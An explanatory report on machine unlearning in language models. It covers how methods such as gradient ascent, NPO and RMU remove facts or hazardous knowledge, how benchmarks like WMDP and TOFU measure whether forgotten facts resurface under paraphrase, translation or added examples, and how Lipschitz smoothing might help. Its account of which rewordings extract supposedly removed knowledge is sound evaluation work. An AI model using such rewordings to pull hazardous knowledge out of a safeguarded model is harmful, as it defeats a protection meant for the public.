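# Does Unlearned Hazardous Content Stay Forgotten When It Is Paraphrased or Translated?

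## What unlearning removes, and why other wordings matter

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen content. Researchers first worked on it to protect privacy. European data-protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a company that has already trained a model on those data would rather not retrain it from scratch. For language models, *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) showed that running training in reverse on particular strings of text was enough to make a model forget them. Safety researchers have since used the same tools to remove from a model, before the public can use it, knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

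A model that no longer answers a question may still answer it when it is reworded. Following a single prompt through a model shows why.

### From a prompt to an answer

A harmless fact is enough to illustrate unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented person, Ainsley Veyra, who has worked since 2019 for an invented corporation, Lunaris Prism. Suppose a model has learned this and a user asks, "Which company has Ainsley Veyra worked for since 2019?"

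Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Veyra" would probably make two or three). For each token, the model looks up an embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called a hidden state, which includes information from earlier tokens. By the last layer, the hidden state for the question mark that ends the prompt has little to do with the question mark itself. The model uses this hidden state to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the model has the fact, a piece such as "Lun" gets most of the probability. The model appends that piece to the text and runs again to produce the next one.

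The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

$$P_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer of T tokens, and θ is the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If "Lunaris Prism" takes three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.99 and 0.98, the probability of the whole answer is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.87.

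The parameters contain no entry for Veyra that someone could delete. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues, against the common comparison with a database, that nobody can cleanly remove one piece of information from a model. The parameters that produce "Lun" here also help produce many other answers. Rewording the question also changes how the model processes it, because different tokens have different embeddings and so produce different hidden states, at least in the early layers. A Spanish version of the question shares almost nothing with the English one except the name and the year. Whether the hidden states become similar in later layers is an empirical question, and much of the disagreement about rewordings depends on the answer.

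### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

The forget set contains examples of what an unlearning method should remove, and the retain set contains examples of permitted knowledge it should leave intact. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) define success as the unlearned model behaving like one trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so practical methods adjust the existing model's parameters.

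Ordinary training raises the probability of the text in the training data. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set F, by minimising

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

For the Veyra question, this lowers the probability from 0.87. As the probability nears zero, its logarithm falls toward minus infinity, and the push on the parameters does not weaken once the fact is gone. Zhang and colleagues found that a model under plain gradient ascent soon loses its general abilities and writes gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. The usual remedy adds a second term, weighted by λ, that rewards good performance on the retain set. This helps, but it did not stop the collapse in their experiments.

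Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), changes the loss itself. It comes from a style of training in which a model sees pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected; NPO keeps only the rejected answers and puts the forget set in their place. With P₀ for the model before unlearning and β for a positive constant, the loss is

$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

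This cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{2\,P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{P_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+P_0(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models give the same probabilities, so W is 1 and NPO's updates are as large as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, W falls to about 0.18 when the probability of "Lunaris Prism" has dropped to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 at a hundredth, where the example has almost no further effect on training. With β = 0.1, W is still 0.89 at a tenth, because NPO approaches gradient ascent as β approaches zero. For logistic regression, a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

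They also tested both on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method compared that both came statistically close to the retrained model and kept most of its general performance.

Both losses average over the forget set only. A wording outside that set adds no term to either formula, so any effect on it comes from the parameters it shares with wordings in the set. A third well-known method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), instead steers the hidden states of forget-set text towards random vectors, as *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) summarises it.

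### A record, a text, and a body of knowledge

How much that by-product matters depends on the reason for removing the content. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) names privacy, copyright and safety as the three reasons. Papers often list them together in one opening sentence, although they require quite different tests.

Consider a request to delete one person's record. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives the right to erasure, although Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still argue over whether and how it reaches trained models. The target is a particular piece of data. Suppose that Ainsley Veyra asks for the removal of her staff profile, and that ten newspaper articles also give her employer. A model retrained without the profile would still answer "Lunaris Prism", to any wording of the question, and as a deletion of that record this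 is a success. (If the profile was the only source, the retrained model would fail on every wording, and a good imitation of it should too. But the standard is still the retrained model, and not silence on the subject.)

Deleting a text concerns its wording. Ren and colleagues cite the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of the newspaper's articles in training. A publisher in that position wants its articles removed from the training data, or at least wants the model not to reproduce them. That aim does not extend to someone else's account of the same events, which is a different text.

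Only hazardous knowledge has to be removed in every wording, because the danger is the same whichever document a procedure came from and however the user phrases the request. Retraining without the data is also not a safe standard for judging whether hazardous knowledge has been unlearned. Bogen and colleagues distinguish discrete items that a developer can leave out of the training data from know-how that a model has pieced together across many sources, with no single item to leave out. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, judge privacy to be the most viable use of unlearning for much the same reason.

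So the forget set is only a sample of what has to disappear. The unlearning scope is everything the model should no longer know afterwards, including rewordings that nobody put in the forget set. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines this scope formally. Two texts are equivalent for a given task if they carry the same unit of knowledge, and the scope of an example is the set of all texts equivalent to it. In practice, though, someone has to decide which texts are equivalent. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that this can mean working out which facts logically imply which others. They took the idea of a scope from earlier work on editing single facts in a model.

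### The WMDP benchmark

Most experiments on hazardous knowledge use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. One version of the paper reports 4,157 questions, but the count differs between versions. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores 25%. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 65.5% on the biology part and 42.9% on the cybersecurity part.

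The questions are called a proxy because they cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help people who want to cause harm, so the experts who wrote the set removed any they judged too sensitive. They kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private check. The models they tested scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the proxy tracks dangerous knowledge in biology.

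Li and colleagues do not let the unlearning method see the test questions. For copyright or privacy, they grant, a developer would know exactly what to delete. With hazardous knowledge the aim is to remove a whole field on the strength of limited samples, and a method that had trained on the test questions could pass by forgetting just those. Their forget set therefore consists of research papers for biology and of documents from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. (For chemistry they only measure. They were unsure that unlearning there would be worth its cost to general abilities.)

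WMDP therefore tests whether unlearning carries over from technical prose to four-choice questions. It tests other changes in wording poorly, because each question appears in only one English version. Liao and colleagues put a question from the biology part to a model that had undergone NPO, and it produced meaningless repeated characters. When they asked the same question in Spanish, the model answered it. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen, but a score near 25% would not have revealed this one.

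### One fact in six forms

"Other wordings" covers several different things, so the table shows the fact about Veyra in six forms. Her pen name, A. V. Thorne, and the head office in Port Ellery are also invented for this example.

| Form | Question | Answer | A rewording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Which company has Ainsley Veyra worked for since 2019? | Lunaris Prism | (the starting point) |
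| Paraphrase | Name the firm that has employed Ainsley Veyra since 2019. | Lunaris Prism | Yes |
| Alias | Which company has A. V. Thorne worked for since 2019? | Lunaris Prism | Yes |
| Reversed question | Who has worked for Lunaris Prism since 2019? | Ainsley Veyra | No |
| Translation | ¿Para qué empresa trabaja Ainsley Veyra desde 2019? | Lunaris Prism | Yes |
| One more step | In which city does Ainsley Veyra's employer have its head office? | Port Ellery | No |

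From here on, a rewording means any change of expression that keeps the meaning. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, has a usable rule for paraphrases, which must ask for the same attribute of the same person without adding facts or changing the task. The rule can be extended to translations. It also excludes adding answer choices, but this report counts that kind of change in question form as a rewording, because the original question with four companies to choose from still asks for Veyra's employer. An alias is a slightly awkward case, since the model has to know that Thorne is Veyra, but the question is about the same person and has the same answer.

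The reversed question and the question with one more step both require inference. The reversed question breaks the rule because it asks for a person instead of a company. *CAP* (2026), which tests unlearned models with probes from the RWKU benchmark, also lists reversed queries separately from synonym swaps and multiple choice. The question with one more step adds a second fact, and a model could fail it because it lacks either fact.

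Inference can still cause harm, even though the definition leaves it out. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may rebuild removed knowledge by recombining facts that were rightly kept. For example, a model that has lost every sentence stating Veyra's employer can still infer that she works for Lunaris Prism if it retains the facts that she runs the Orvanna observatory and that Lunaris Prism employs everyone there. Preventing this may be harder than handling paraphrases, but removing knowledge across all wordings would not solve it, so it should not count against a method that copes well with paraphrases.

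### Three ways to reach the wordings that nobody listed

Even if only strict rewordings count, a developer cannot list them all. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) calls the difficulty of covering unseen paraphrases a central challenge for methods that start from a forget set. Researchers have three views on how to respond: smooth the model's output around each target, train on the rewordings, or change the model's representations.

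Smoothing is meant to cover other wordings without listing them. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (2024) proposes Just in Time unlearning, which makes several slightly perturbed copies of each forget-set example and needs no retain set. *Jellyfish* (2026) describes the principle as reducing how sensitive the model's output is to changes in its input. The original experiments used image classifiers, where a small perturbation is easy to picture. A word such as "company" can't be changed by a tiny amount, so with a language model the noise has to go into the embeddings. The hope is that a paraphrase falls within the region where training has reduced the model's sensitivity.

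A simpler approach is to train on the rewordings. Yoon and colleagues paraphrase the questions in the forget set into a variety of sentence structures before running the unlearning method. They were mainly trying to prevent a different failure, in which a model recovers forgotten answers after later training on harmless sentences with the same structure, but their method also averages the loss over more wordings.

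The case for changing a model's representations rests on a guess that an English question, its paraphrase and its Spanish translation all produce similar hidden states by the middle layers. If they do, a method such as RMU, which displaces those states, could handle every wording at once, including those nobody thought of.

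## How robustness to rewording is measured

Each of these approaches relies on a guess about wordings outside the forget set, so each needs to be tested on such wordings. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) warned in *TOFU* that an unlearning method might alter a model's output only around one particular question, which would make its apparent success misleading. A test for this has six steps: choose the facts, reword the questions, check that the rewordings keep their meaning, query the model before and after unlearning, score the answers, and compare them with those of a model that never learned the content.

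### From a list of facts to a comparison

The test must use facts that the model knows, and the answers should be hard to guess. TOFU's designers teach the model the facts by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small dataset. This dataset is based on biographies of invented authors, which GPT-4 wrote from preset attributes such as a birthplace and the parents' jobs. Since these authors don't exist, the model has no other source for the facts. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unlearning That Lasts* that many TOFU questions need only a yes or a no, so a model with no knowledge would get about half of those right. Their own dataset, Less Prominent Facts (LPF), has 100 open questions for the model to forget. They cover five historical events, such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and the answers are specific dates, names or places.

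Another language model usually writes the rewordings. The instructions in *SAUL* (2026) tell it to keep the exact meaning, the answer and the type of question, but to change the sentence structure and copy no more than three words in a row. Singh and colleagues asked three small models for five paraphrases each, which gives 15 per question. When they also trained on paraphrases, they had a fourth model write those, so that no method could pass by having seen the test wordings. *Cascade* (2026) goes further from the original question. It uses eleven prompts for each of 400 TOFU questions, including indirect questions and prompts with a partial clue. (A clue adds information, so those prompts are not rewordings in the strict sense.)

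A model instructed to reword a question without changing its meaning may still change it. For example, "Which company did Ainsley Veyra found in 2019?" looks like a paraphrase of the question about her employer, but founding a company is different from working for one, so a model that doesn't answer "Lunaris Prism" hasn't made a mistake. Someone therefore has to read at least a sample of the rewordings. Testing the original model on both versions also helps, because if it answers the original question but fails on the rewording, the rewording may have changed the meaning.

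Another reason to query the model before unlearning as well as after is that rewording uncovers knowledge even in an unaltered model. Singh and colleagues tested this on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. Before unlearning, their model answered 61.1% of the direct questions in their original wording. When they added nine paraphrases, with and without solved examples in front, it answered 78.6% in at least one form. After unlearning with NPO, the same additions raised the figure from 24.4% to 50.4%. Testing only the original wording therefore missed much of the knowledge that remained after NPO, but part of the rise would have appeared without any unlearning.

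The last comparison is with a model that never learned the content. This is easy for TOFU, because a researcher can fine-tune the same starting model on only the remaining authors. The comparison should be between outputs rather than losses. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) used several unlearning methods to match a retrained model's loss on the forget set in a small image classifier, and found that their outputs could still differ greatly from the retrained model's and from one another's. For hazardous knowledge learned in the main training run, producing such a reference model is too expensive, so the tester has to compare against the score that guessing would produce.

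### Multiple-choice accuracy

With four options per question, accuracy is the share of N questions on which the model gives the correct option c* a higher probability than any other:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_{c}P_\theta(c\mid q_i)=c_i^*\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A model that retains a fraction k of the facts and guesses the rest should score k + (1 − k)/4, so a score of 40% corresponds to retaining 20% of the facts, and 25% to retaining none. A score far below 25% is also a warning sign, because a model can be wrong that consistently only if some part of it still identifies the correct option.

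Li and colleagues treat a low score on WMDP as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. The score depends only on how the model ranks four options, so a model that can no longer rank them correctly can still write out the answer to an open question. A model can also rank the options well after it has lost the ability to write a sentence.

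### Word overlap, probability and extraction

For open questions many benchmarks use ROUGE-L recall. It takes the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the reference answer and in the model's answer (other words may come in between), and divides its length by the number of words in the reference:

$$\text{ROUGE-L recall}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\text{reference},\text{answer})}{|\text{reference}|}$$

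The reference answer "Ainsley Veyra has worked for Lunaris Prism since 2019" has nine words. The answer "Since 2019 her employer has been Lunaris Prism" is correct, but it shares only three of those words in the same order ("has", "Lunaris" and "Prism"), so it scores 3/9, or 0.33. "Ainsley Veyra has worked for Corvane Optics since 2019" is false, but it shares seven and scores 7/9, or 0.78. Singh and colleagues give a similar example about the capital of France, in which a correct answer scores 0.5 and a wrong one 0.83.

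Answer probability avoids generating text at all. The tester feeds in the reference answer a, reads off the probability that the model gives it, and corrects for its length in tokens:

$$\text{Prob}(a\mid q)=P_\theta(a\mid q)^{1/|a|}$$

For "Lunaris Prism" with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.98, the score is 0.96. If unlearning lowers all three to 0.6, the score falls to 0.6, but a model that always picks the most probable token will still print "Lunaris Prism" because no other token can have a probability above 0.4. The score also covers only one phrasing, and the model may have shifted probability to another phrasing of the same fact. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) therefore also computes a paraphrase probability, the geometric mean of this score over several phrasings of the answer.

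Extraction strength scores the text a model generates as 1 − k/T, where T is the length of the answer in tokens and k is the smallest number of those tokens the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses it as a low-compute guide for choosing training settings and describes its weakness. If a model gets only the last token of an answer wrong, its extraction strength is zero, the same as if it had gotten every word wrong.

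### The truth ratio and forget quality

TOFU's main score compares a true answer with false ones. For each question, GPT-4 paraphrased the correct answer, which gives ã, and wrote a set A of five false answers in the same format. The truth ratio is the average length-corrected probability of the false answers divided by that of the paraphrased true one:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P_\theta(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P_\theta(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

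The ratio is the average probability the model assigns to the false answers divided by the probability it assigns to a paraphrase of the true one. If those probabilities are 0.06 and 0.6, the ratio is 0.1 and the model strongly favors the true answer, whereas at 0.09 and 0.1 the ratio is 0.9 and it barely does. Maini and colleagues paraphrased the true answer because fine-tuning may have inflated the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

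Later papers use the name "truth ratio" for other quantities. *Replay What Matters* (2026) replaces the average over false answers with a geometric mean. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* divides the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the correct and incorrect ones, so a higher value means the model favors the correct answer more, the reverse of TOFU's version. In the example where the model clearly knows the fact, this version gives 0.91, almost the same number that TOFU's version gives when the model has nearly lost the fact. Comparing truth ratios between papers therefore requires checking the formula each one uses.

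A single truth ratio says little, because a model that has never heard of an author may still find some false answers more plausible than others. Forget quality therefore compares the ratios for the whole forget set with those of the retrained model. Let F_u(r) and F_r(r) be the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most r in the unlearned and the retrained model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between these two curves:

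$$D=\max_r\,|F_u(r)-F_r(r)|$$

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) defines forget quality as the p-value of this test, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) treats a p-value above 0.05 as successful unlearning. Other papers report the p-value's base-10 logarithm, which puts the threshold at about −1.3 and a perfect score at 0.

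The result depends heavily on the reference answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter model. Log forget quality improved from −20.73 to −5.03, yet in the paper's printed examples the model still repeated the forget-set answers word for word. When they computed the score with the original answers instead of the paraphrases, it fell to −31.05. Even the score of −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, which fails the 0.05 threshold. The score is misleading when people use it to rank methods or to report an improvement.

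The 0.05 threshold can miss large differences when the test has few questions. With 40 questions, the size of TOFU's smallest forget set, the two curves can be about 0.30 apart at their widest point and still pass. With 400 questions, the size of the largest set, the limit is about 0.10.

TOFU's truth ratio also rewords only the answer and leaves the question as it was in training. A good forget quality is therefore not evidence about paraphrased questions unless it is recomputed on them. *TULIP* (2026) recomputes it on TOFU's rephrased questions and reports sharp drops for NPO and for SimNPO, a simplified variant of NPO.

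Cho and colleagues propose to drop fixed reference answers. Their score, FADE, samples 100 answers per question from the retrained model and from the unlearned one, then measures how much less probable each model finds the other's answers than its own. With P_r for the retrained model:

$$\text{FADE}=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_r}\!\left[\log\frac{P_r(a\mid q)}{P_\theta(a\mid q)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(a\mid q)}{P_r(a\mid q)}\right]$$

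A value near zero means the two models behave alike on that question. By this measure, many models were less like the retrained model after unlearning than before. This gap matters less for hazardous knowledge than for privacy, because a model that answers "No idea" to every question about Veyra scores badly but reveals nothing.

### A judge model's verdict

The remaining option is to have another language model grade the answer. Singh and colleagues give Gemini 2.5 Flash the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and ask whether the response is correct, yes or no. The judge counts a refusal as correct if it reveals the key name, which is the right rule for detecting a leak. The score J is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and accuracy is its mean.

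Yüce and colleagues checked the judge against six human evaluators on 360 answers. All six gave the same verdict on 96.7% of the answers, and the judge matched human opinion far better than ROUGE-L did. However, the evaluators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have biased them towards it. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model changed the leak rates by at most one point, but both models come from the same company and may share mistakes. One final round of evaluation cost about $180 in judge fees, so they used the judge only on finished models.

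### Average and worst-case scoring

With several wordings per fact, someone has to decide how to combine the verdicts. Let I_ij be 1 if the model reveals fact i under wording j, and 0 otherwise. For N facts and m wordings there are two natural summaries:

$$\text{Average leak rate}=\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}I_{ij}\qquad\quad \text{Worst-case leak rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}I_{ij}$$

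The worst-case leak rate counts a fact as leaked if at least one wording brings it out.

Suppose a tester asks a model for each of 100 facts in five wordings, and each wording leaks 10% of the facts. The average leak rate is 10%, but the worst-case rate, which is the share of facts someone could get by trying all five wordings, depends on whether the same facts leak each time. It is 10% if the same ten facts leak every time, about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if the leaks are independent, and 50% if no fact leaks twice.

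Different prompts seem to draw out mostly the same facts. In one of Singh and colleagues' runs with RMU on LPF, 14% of the facts leaked under at least one paraphrase, 16% leaked when solved examples preceded the paraphrases, and 19% leaked under one or the other. If the two sets of leaks had been independent, the combined figure would have been 28%. Adding fill-in-the-blank questions and hints raised the worst-case rate by no more than one percentage point for any method, so on this dataset those extra forms exposed almost nothing that fifteen English paraphrases had missed.

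Singh and colleagues evaluate JensUn, a method that trains the model towards a fixed refusal, using worst-case scoring on the forget set. They ask each paraphrase alone and again after three solved questions from the retain set, and count a fact as forgotten only if every answer is wrong. On the retain set they use the average, because the aim there is to measure how well the model usually serves an honest user.

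Yüce and colleagues adopt the same protocol for their own method, ATWU, which learns which tokens in the forget set to suppress. They add a correction for what the model could do beforehand. With J_W for the worst-case score on the forget set and J_avg for the average on the retain set:

$$\text{FQ}=\left[1-\frac{J_W}{J_W^{\text{orig}}}\right]_+\qquad \text{RD}=\left[1-\frac{J_{avg}}{J_{avg}^{\text{orig}}}\right]_+\qquad \text{UQ}=\left[\text{FQ}-\text{RD}\right]_+$$

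The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. FQ (forget quality) is the relative fall in leaks, RD (retain degradation) is the relative loss of permitted answers, and UQ (unlearning quality) is FQ minus RD. A worst-case score of 0.2 gives an FQ of 0.78 if the original model scored 0.9, but only 0.5 if it scored 0.4. TOFU also uses the term "forget quality", but for a p-value unrelated to this FQ.

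These scores can lead to very different conclusions than scores that take less compute. On TOFU, Yüce and colleagues compared ATWU with FUNDIAL, another method that weights tokens. The gap in extraction strength between the retain and forget sets was nearly the same, at 0.717 for ATWU and 0.712 for FUNDIAL, but their UQ scores were 78.1 and 35.4 out of 100.

For hazardous knowledge, the worst case is the better summary because someone who wants the answer needs only one wording that works. But the worst-case rate can only rise as the tester adds wordings, so it means little unless the number of wordings is also given. With fifteen wordings and independent leaks, the model in the example would go from 41% to 79%. Lucky guesses also raise the rate. A model that guesses afresh each time will be right at least once in five wordings 76% of the time on a four-option question and 97% of the time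 on a yes-or-no question, which is a good reason to use open questions. The judge's false alarms add up in the same way. If the judge wrongly reported a leak in 1% of answers, independently, about a quarter of well-forgotten facts would count as leaked after 30 answers each. Singh and colleagues found worst-case rates of 0% for some models, so their judge must have a much lower false-alarm rate than that, at least on refusals and gibberish.

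### Three misleading results and their controls

A collapsed model can look robust to rewording. After plain gradient ascent on LPF, Singh and colleagues' model revealed none of the forget facts in any wording, but it also answered none of the retain questions. The control for this is to ask about permitted facts in several wordings and to examine ordinary conversation. TOFU's control is model utility, the harmonic mean of nine numbers. These are answer probability, ROUGE-L recall, and max(0, 1 − R_truth), each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. The harmonic mean is near zero if any one of the nine is near zero.

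General multiple-choice tests are a weak control for collapse. On RWKU, gradient ascent lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, only from 63.4% to 57.2%. Its written answers were ruined. Singh and colleagues measured this with a win rate, for which a judge compares the answers of the unlearned and the original model to everyday requests:

$$\text{Win rate}=\frac{\text{wins}+0.5\times\text{ties}}{\text{wins}+\text{ties}+\text{losses}}$$

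A model unharmed by unlearning should score about 0.5, but this one scored 0.01. The variety of its consecutive word pairs and triples, used to measure repetition, fell from 708 to 69.

A poor translation can make a model appear to have forgotten a fact. If a translation program takes "company" to mean companionship, the Spanish question will be about Veyra's friends, and no model will answer "Lunaris Prism". To control for this, evaluators can ask the original model the same translated question and count only the facts it could give in that wording. Suppose the original model answers 90% of the questions in English and 40% in Spanish, and after unlearning it answers 18% and 8%. The final score is lower in Spanish, but accuracy has fallen by 80% in both languages relative to the starting point. A low starting score could be due to bad translations or to the model's weak Spanish, so a bilingual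 reader still has to check the translations. The protocol in *Unlearning That Lasts* can't measure robustness to translation as it stands, because LPF is entirely in English.

A reworded answer can lower ROUGE even when the model gave the fact, as the sentence about Veyra's employer did. Scoring against a paraphrased reference as well catches some of these cases, and a judge should catch most of the rest if people check a sample of its verdicts. It also helps to test the score before using it to test a method. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, applies each score to one pool of models that contain the target knowledge and another pool that never learned it. A score that can't separate the two pools is unsuitable for ranking unlearning methods.

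### Which benchmarks contain hazardous content

Most of this apparatus has grown up around harmless facts.

| Benchmark | Content | Hazardous? | Form of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, chemistry | Yes, as a proxy | Four options, one English wording |
| TOFU | Invented authors | No | Open and yes-or-no questions, with rephrased versions |
| Who's Harry Potter | Novels | No | Questions and answers |
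| MUSE | News articles and books | No | Text completion, questions, tests for traces of training data |
| RWKU | Famous people | No | Blanks, open questions, adversarial prompts |
| LPF | Five historical events | No | Open questions with 15 paraphrases |

*Erasing Without Remembering* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces UGBench to test whether unlearning generalises to other wordings. UGBench draws on TOFU, Harry Potter and a set of general facts, which leaves WMDP as the only one of these benchmarks with hazardous content. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) tests robustness on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but it continues the conversation and asks the model to correct itself instead of rewording the questions.

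There are good reasons to doubt that results from TOFU carry over to hazardous knowledge. A TOFU model learns its facts in a brief fine-tuning run on a known set of 4,000 questions and answers, whereas a model acquires hazardous knowledge in its main training run, from many sources that also cover permitted science. Yes-or-no scoring also suits a fact such as an employer's name better than a procedure, because it misses partial answers that can already be useful to someone.

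Results do not carry over reliably even between two harmless benchmarks. Yüce and colleagues tested direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer, and gradient ascent with a retain term. Direct preference optimisation had the higher UQ on TOFU (44.5 against 22.4) but the lower UQ on RWKU (0 against 45.2). Yüce and colleagues used a different model for each benchmark, so the content may not fully explain the reversal.

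Each TOFU fact is isolated, and the unlearning method is given its only source in full. If a method still leaks such a fact when it is paraphrased, there is little reason to expect the method to do better on knowledge spread over thousands of documents. Passing TOFU is much weaker evidence that a method will work on hazardous knowledge.

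## The case for smoothing with random noise: Lipschitz regularisation

Smoothing requires the fewest resources of the three ways to extend unlearning to wordings that nobody listed. Training on rewordings requires someone to write them, which for hazardous knowledge means producing more hazardous text. Smoothing requires only the forget set and random numbers. The hope that it works rests on a mathematical limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes slightly.

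### The Lipschitz bound

Let f be the function that a model computes from an input x to a list of output probabilities, and let ‖·‖ be the length of a vector. The function is Lipschitz continuous if some number L satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le L\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of inputs x and y. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant. If it is 2, an input change of length 0.1 can change the output by at most 0.2.

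This constant depends on the steepest place anywhere in the function. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, limits it for image classifiers by capping how much each layer can stretch a vector. A language model could hardly work under a tight cap of that kind, because "since 2019" and "until 2019" differ by one word and need different answers. Local smoothing therefore limits the steepness only around chosen points. For a target x₀ and a perturbation radius r, which is the largest distance from x₀ that the smoothing covers, the local constant is

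$$L(x_0,r)=\max_{0<\|\delta\|\le r}\frac{\|f(x_0+\delta)-f(x_0)\|}{\|\delta\|}$$

Multiplying both sides by ‖δ‖, which is at most r, gives a bound for the whole region:

$$\|f(x_0+\delta)-f(x_0)\|\le L(x_0,r)\,\|\delta\|\le L(x_0,r)\,r$$

No single probability can change by more than the whole list does. Suppose unlearning has cut the probability of "Lun", the first piece of "Lunaris Prism", from 0.9 to 0.01 for the original question about Veyra's employer. If the local constant is 0.5 and the radius is 0.2, the probability of "Lun" is at most 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.11 for every input in the region.

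The bound also gives a distance from x₀ within which the old answer can't return as the model's first choice. Suppose another token leads "Lun" by a margin m at x₀. The gap between two entries in a list can change by at most √2 times the change in the list, so "Lun" can't overtake that token at any distance below m/(√2 L). With a margin of 0.6 and a constant of 0.5, that distance is about 0.85, and the guarantee holds as long as the smoothing extends that far.

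The best argument for smoothing is that the bound holds at every point in the region, so it covers any wording that falls inside, including wordings nobody thought of. The developer only has to make the model forget one point, x₀, for the forgetting to extend to the rest of the region. The bound doesn't depend on inputs far from x₀, so permitted knowledge should in principle be safe. The argument assumes that a paraphrase lies within the radius, and only experiments can show whether it does.

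### How Just in Time unlearning works

Foster, Fogarty and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning at Scale via Lipschitz Regularization*, turned this idea into Just in Time unlearning (JiT). They later revised the paper under the title *An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning*. Suppose that an image classifier has to forget a photo of a rocket. JiT takes five steps:

1. Make N copies of the photo.
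2. Add noise to each copy, drawing a separate random number for every pixel value from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Run the original and the copies through the classifier and measure how far each copy's output is from the original's.
4. Divide each of these distances by the length of the noise, and take the average.
5. Adjust the parameters to make the average smaller.

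The loss for one photo x is

$$\ell(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\|f_\theta(x)-f_\theta(x+\xi_j)\|}{\|\xi_j\|},\qquad \xi_j\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

where ξⱼ is the noise on copy j. It contains no label. Foster and colleagues call this setting zero-shot, meaning that the method has only the trained model and the data to forget.

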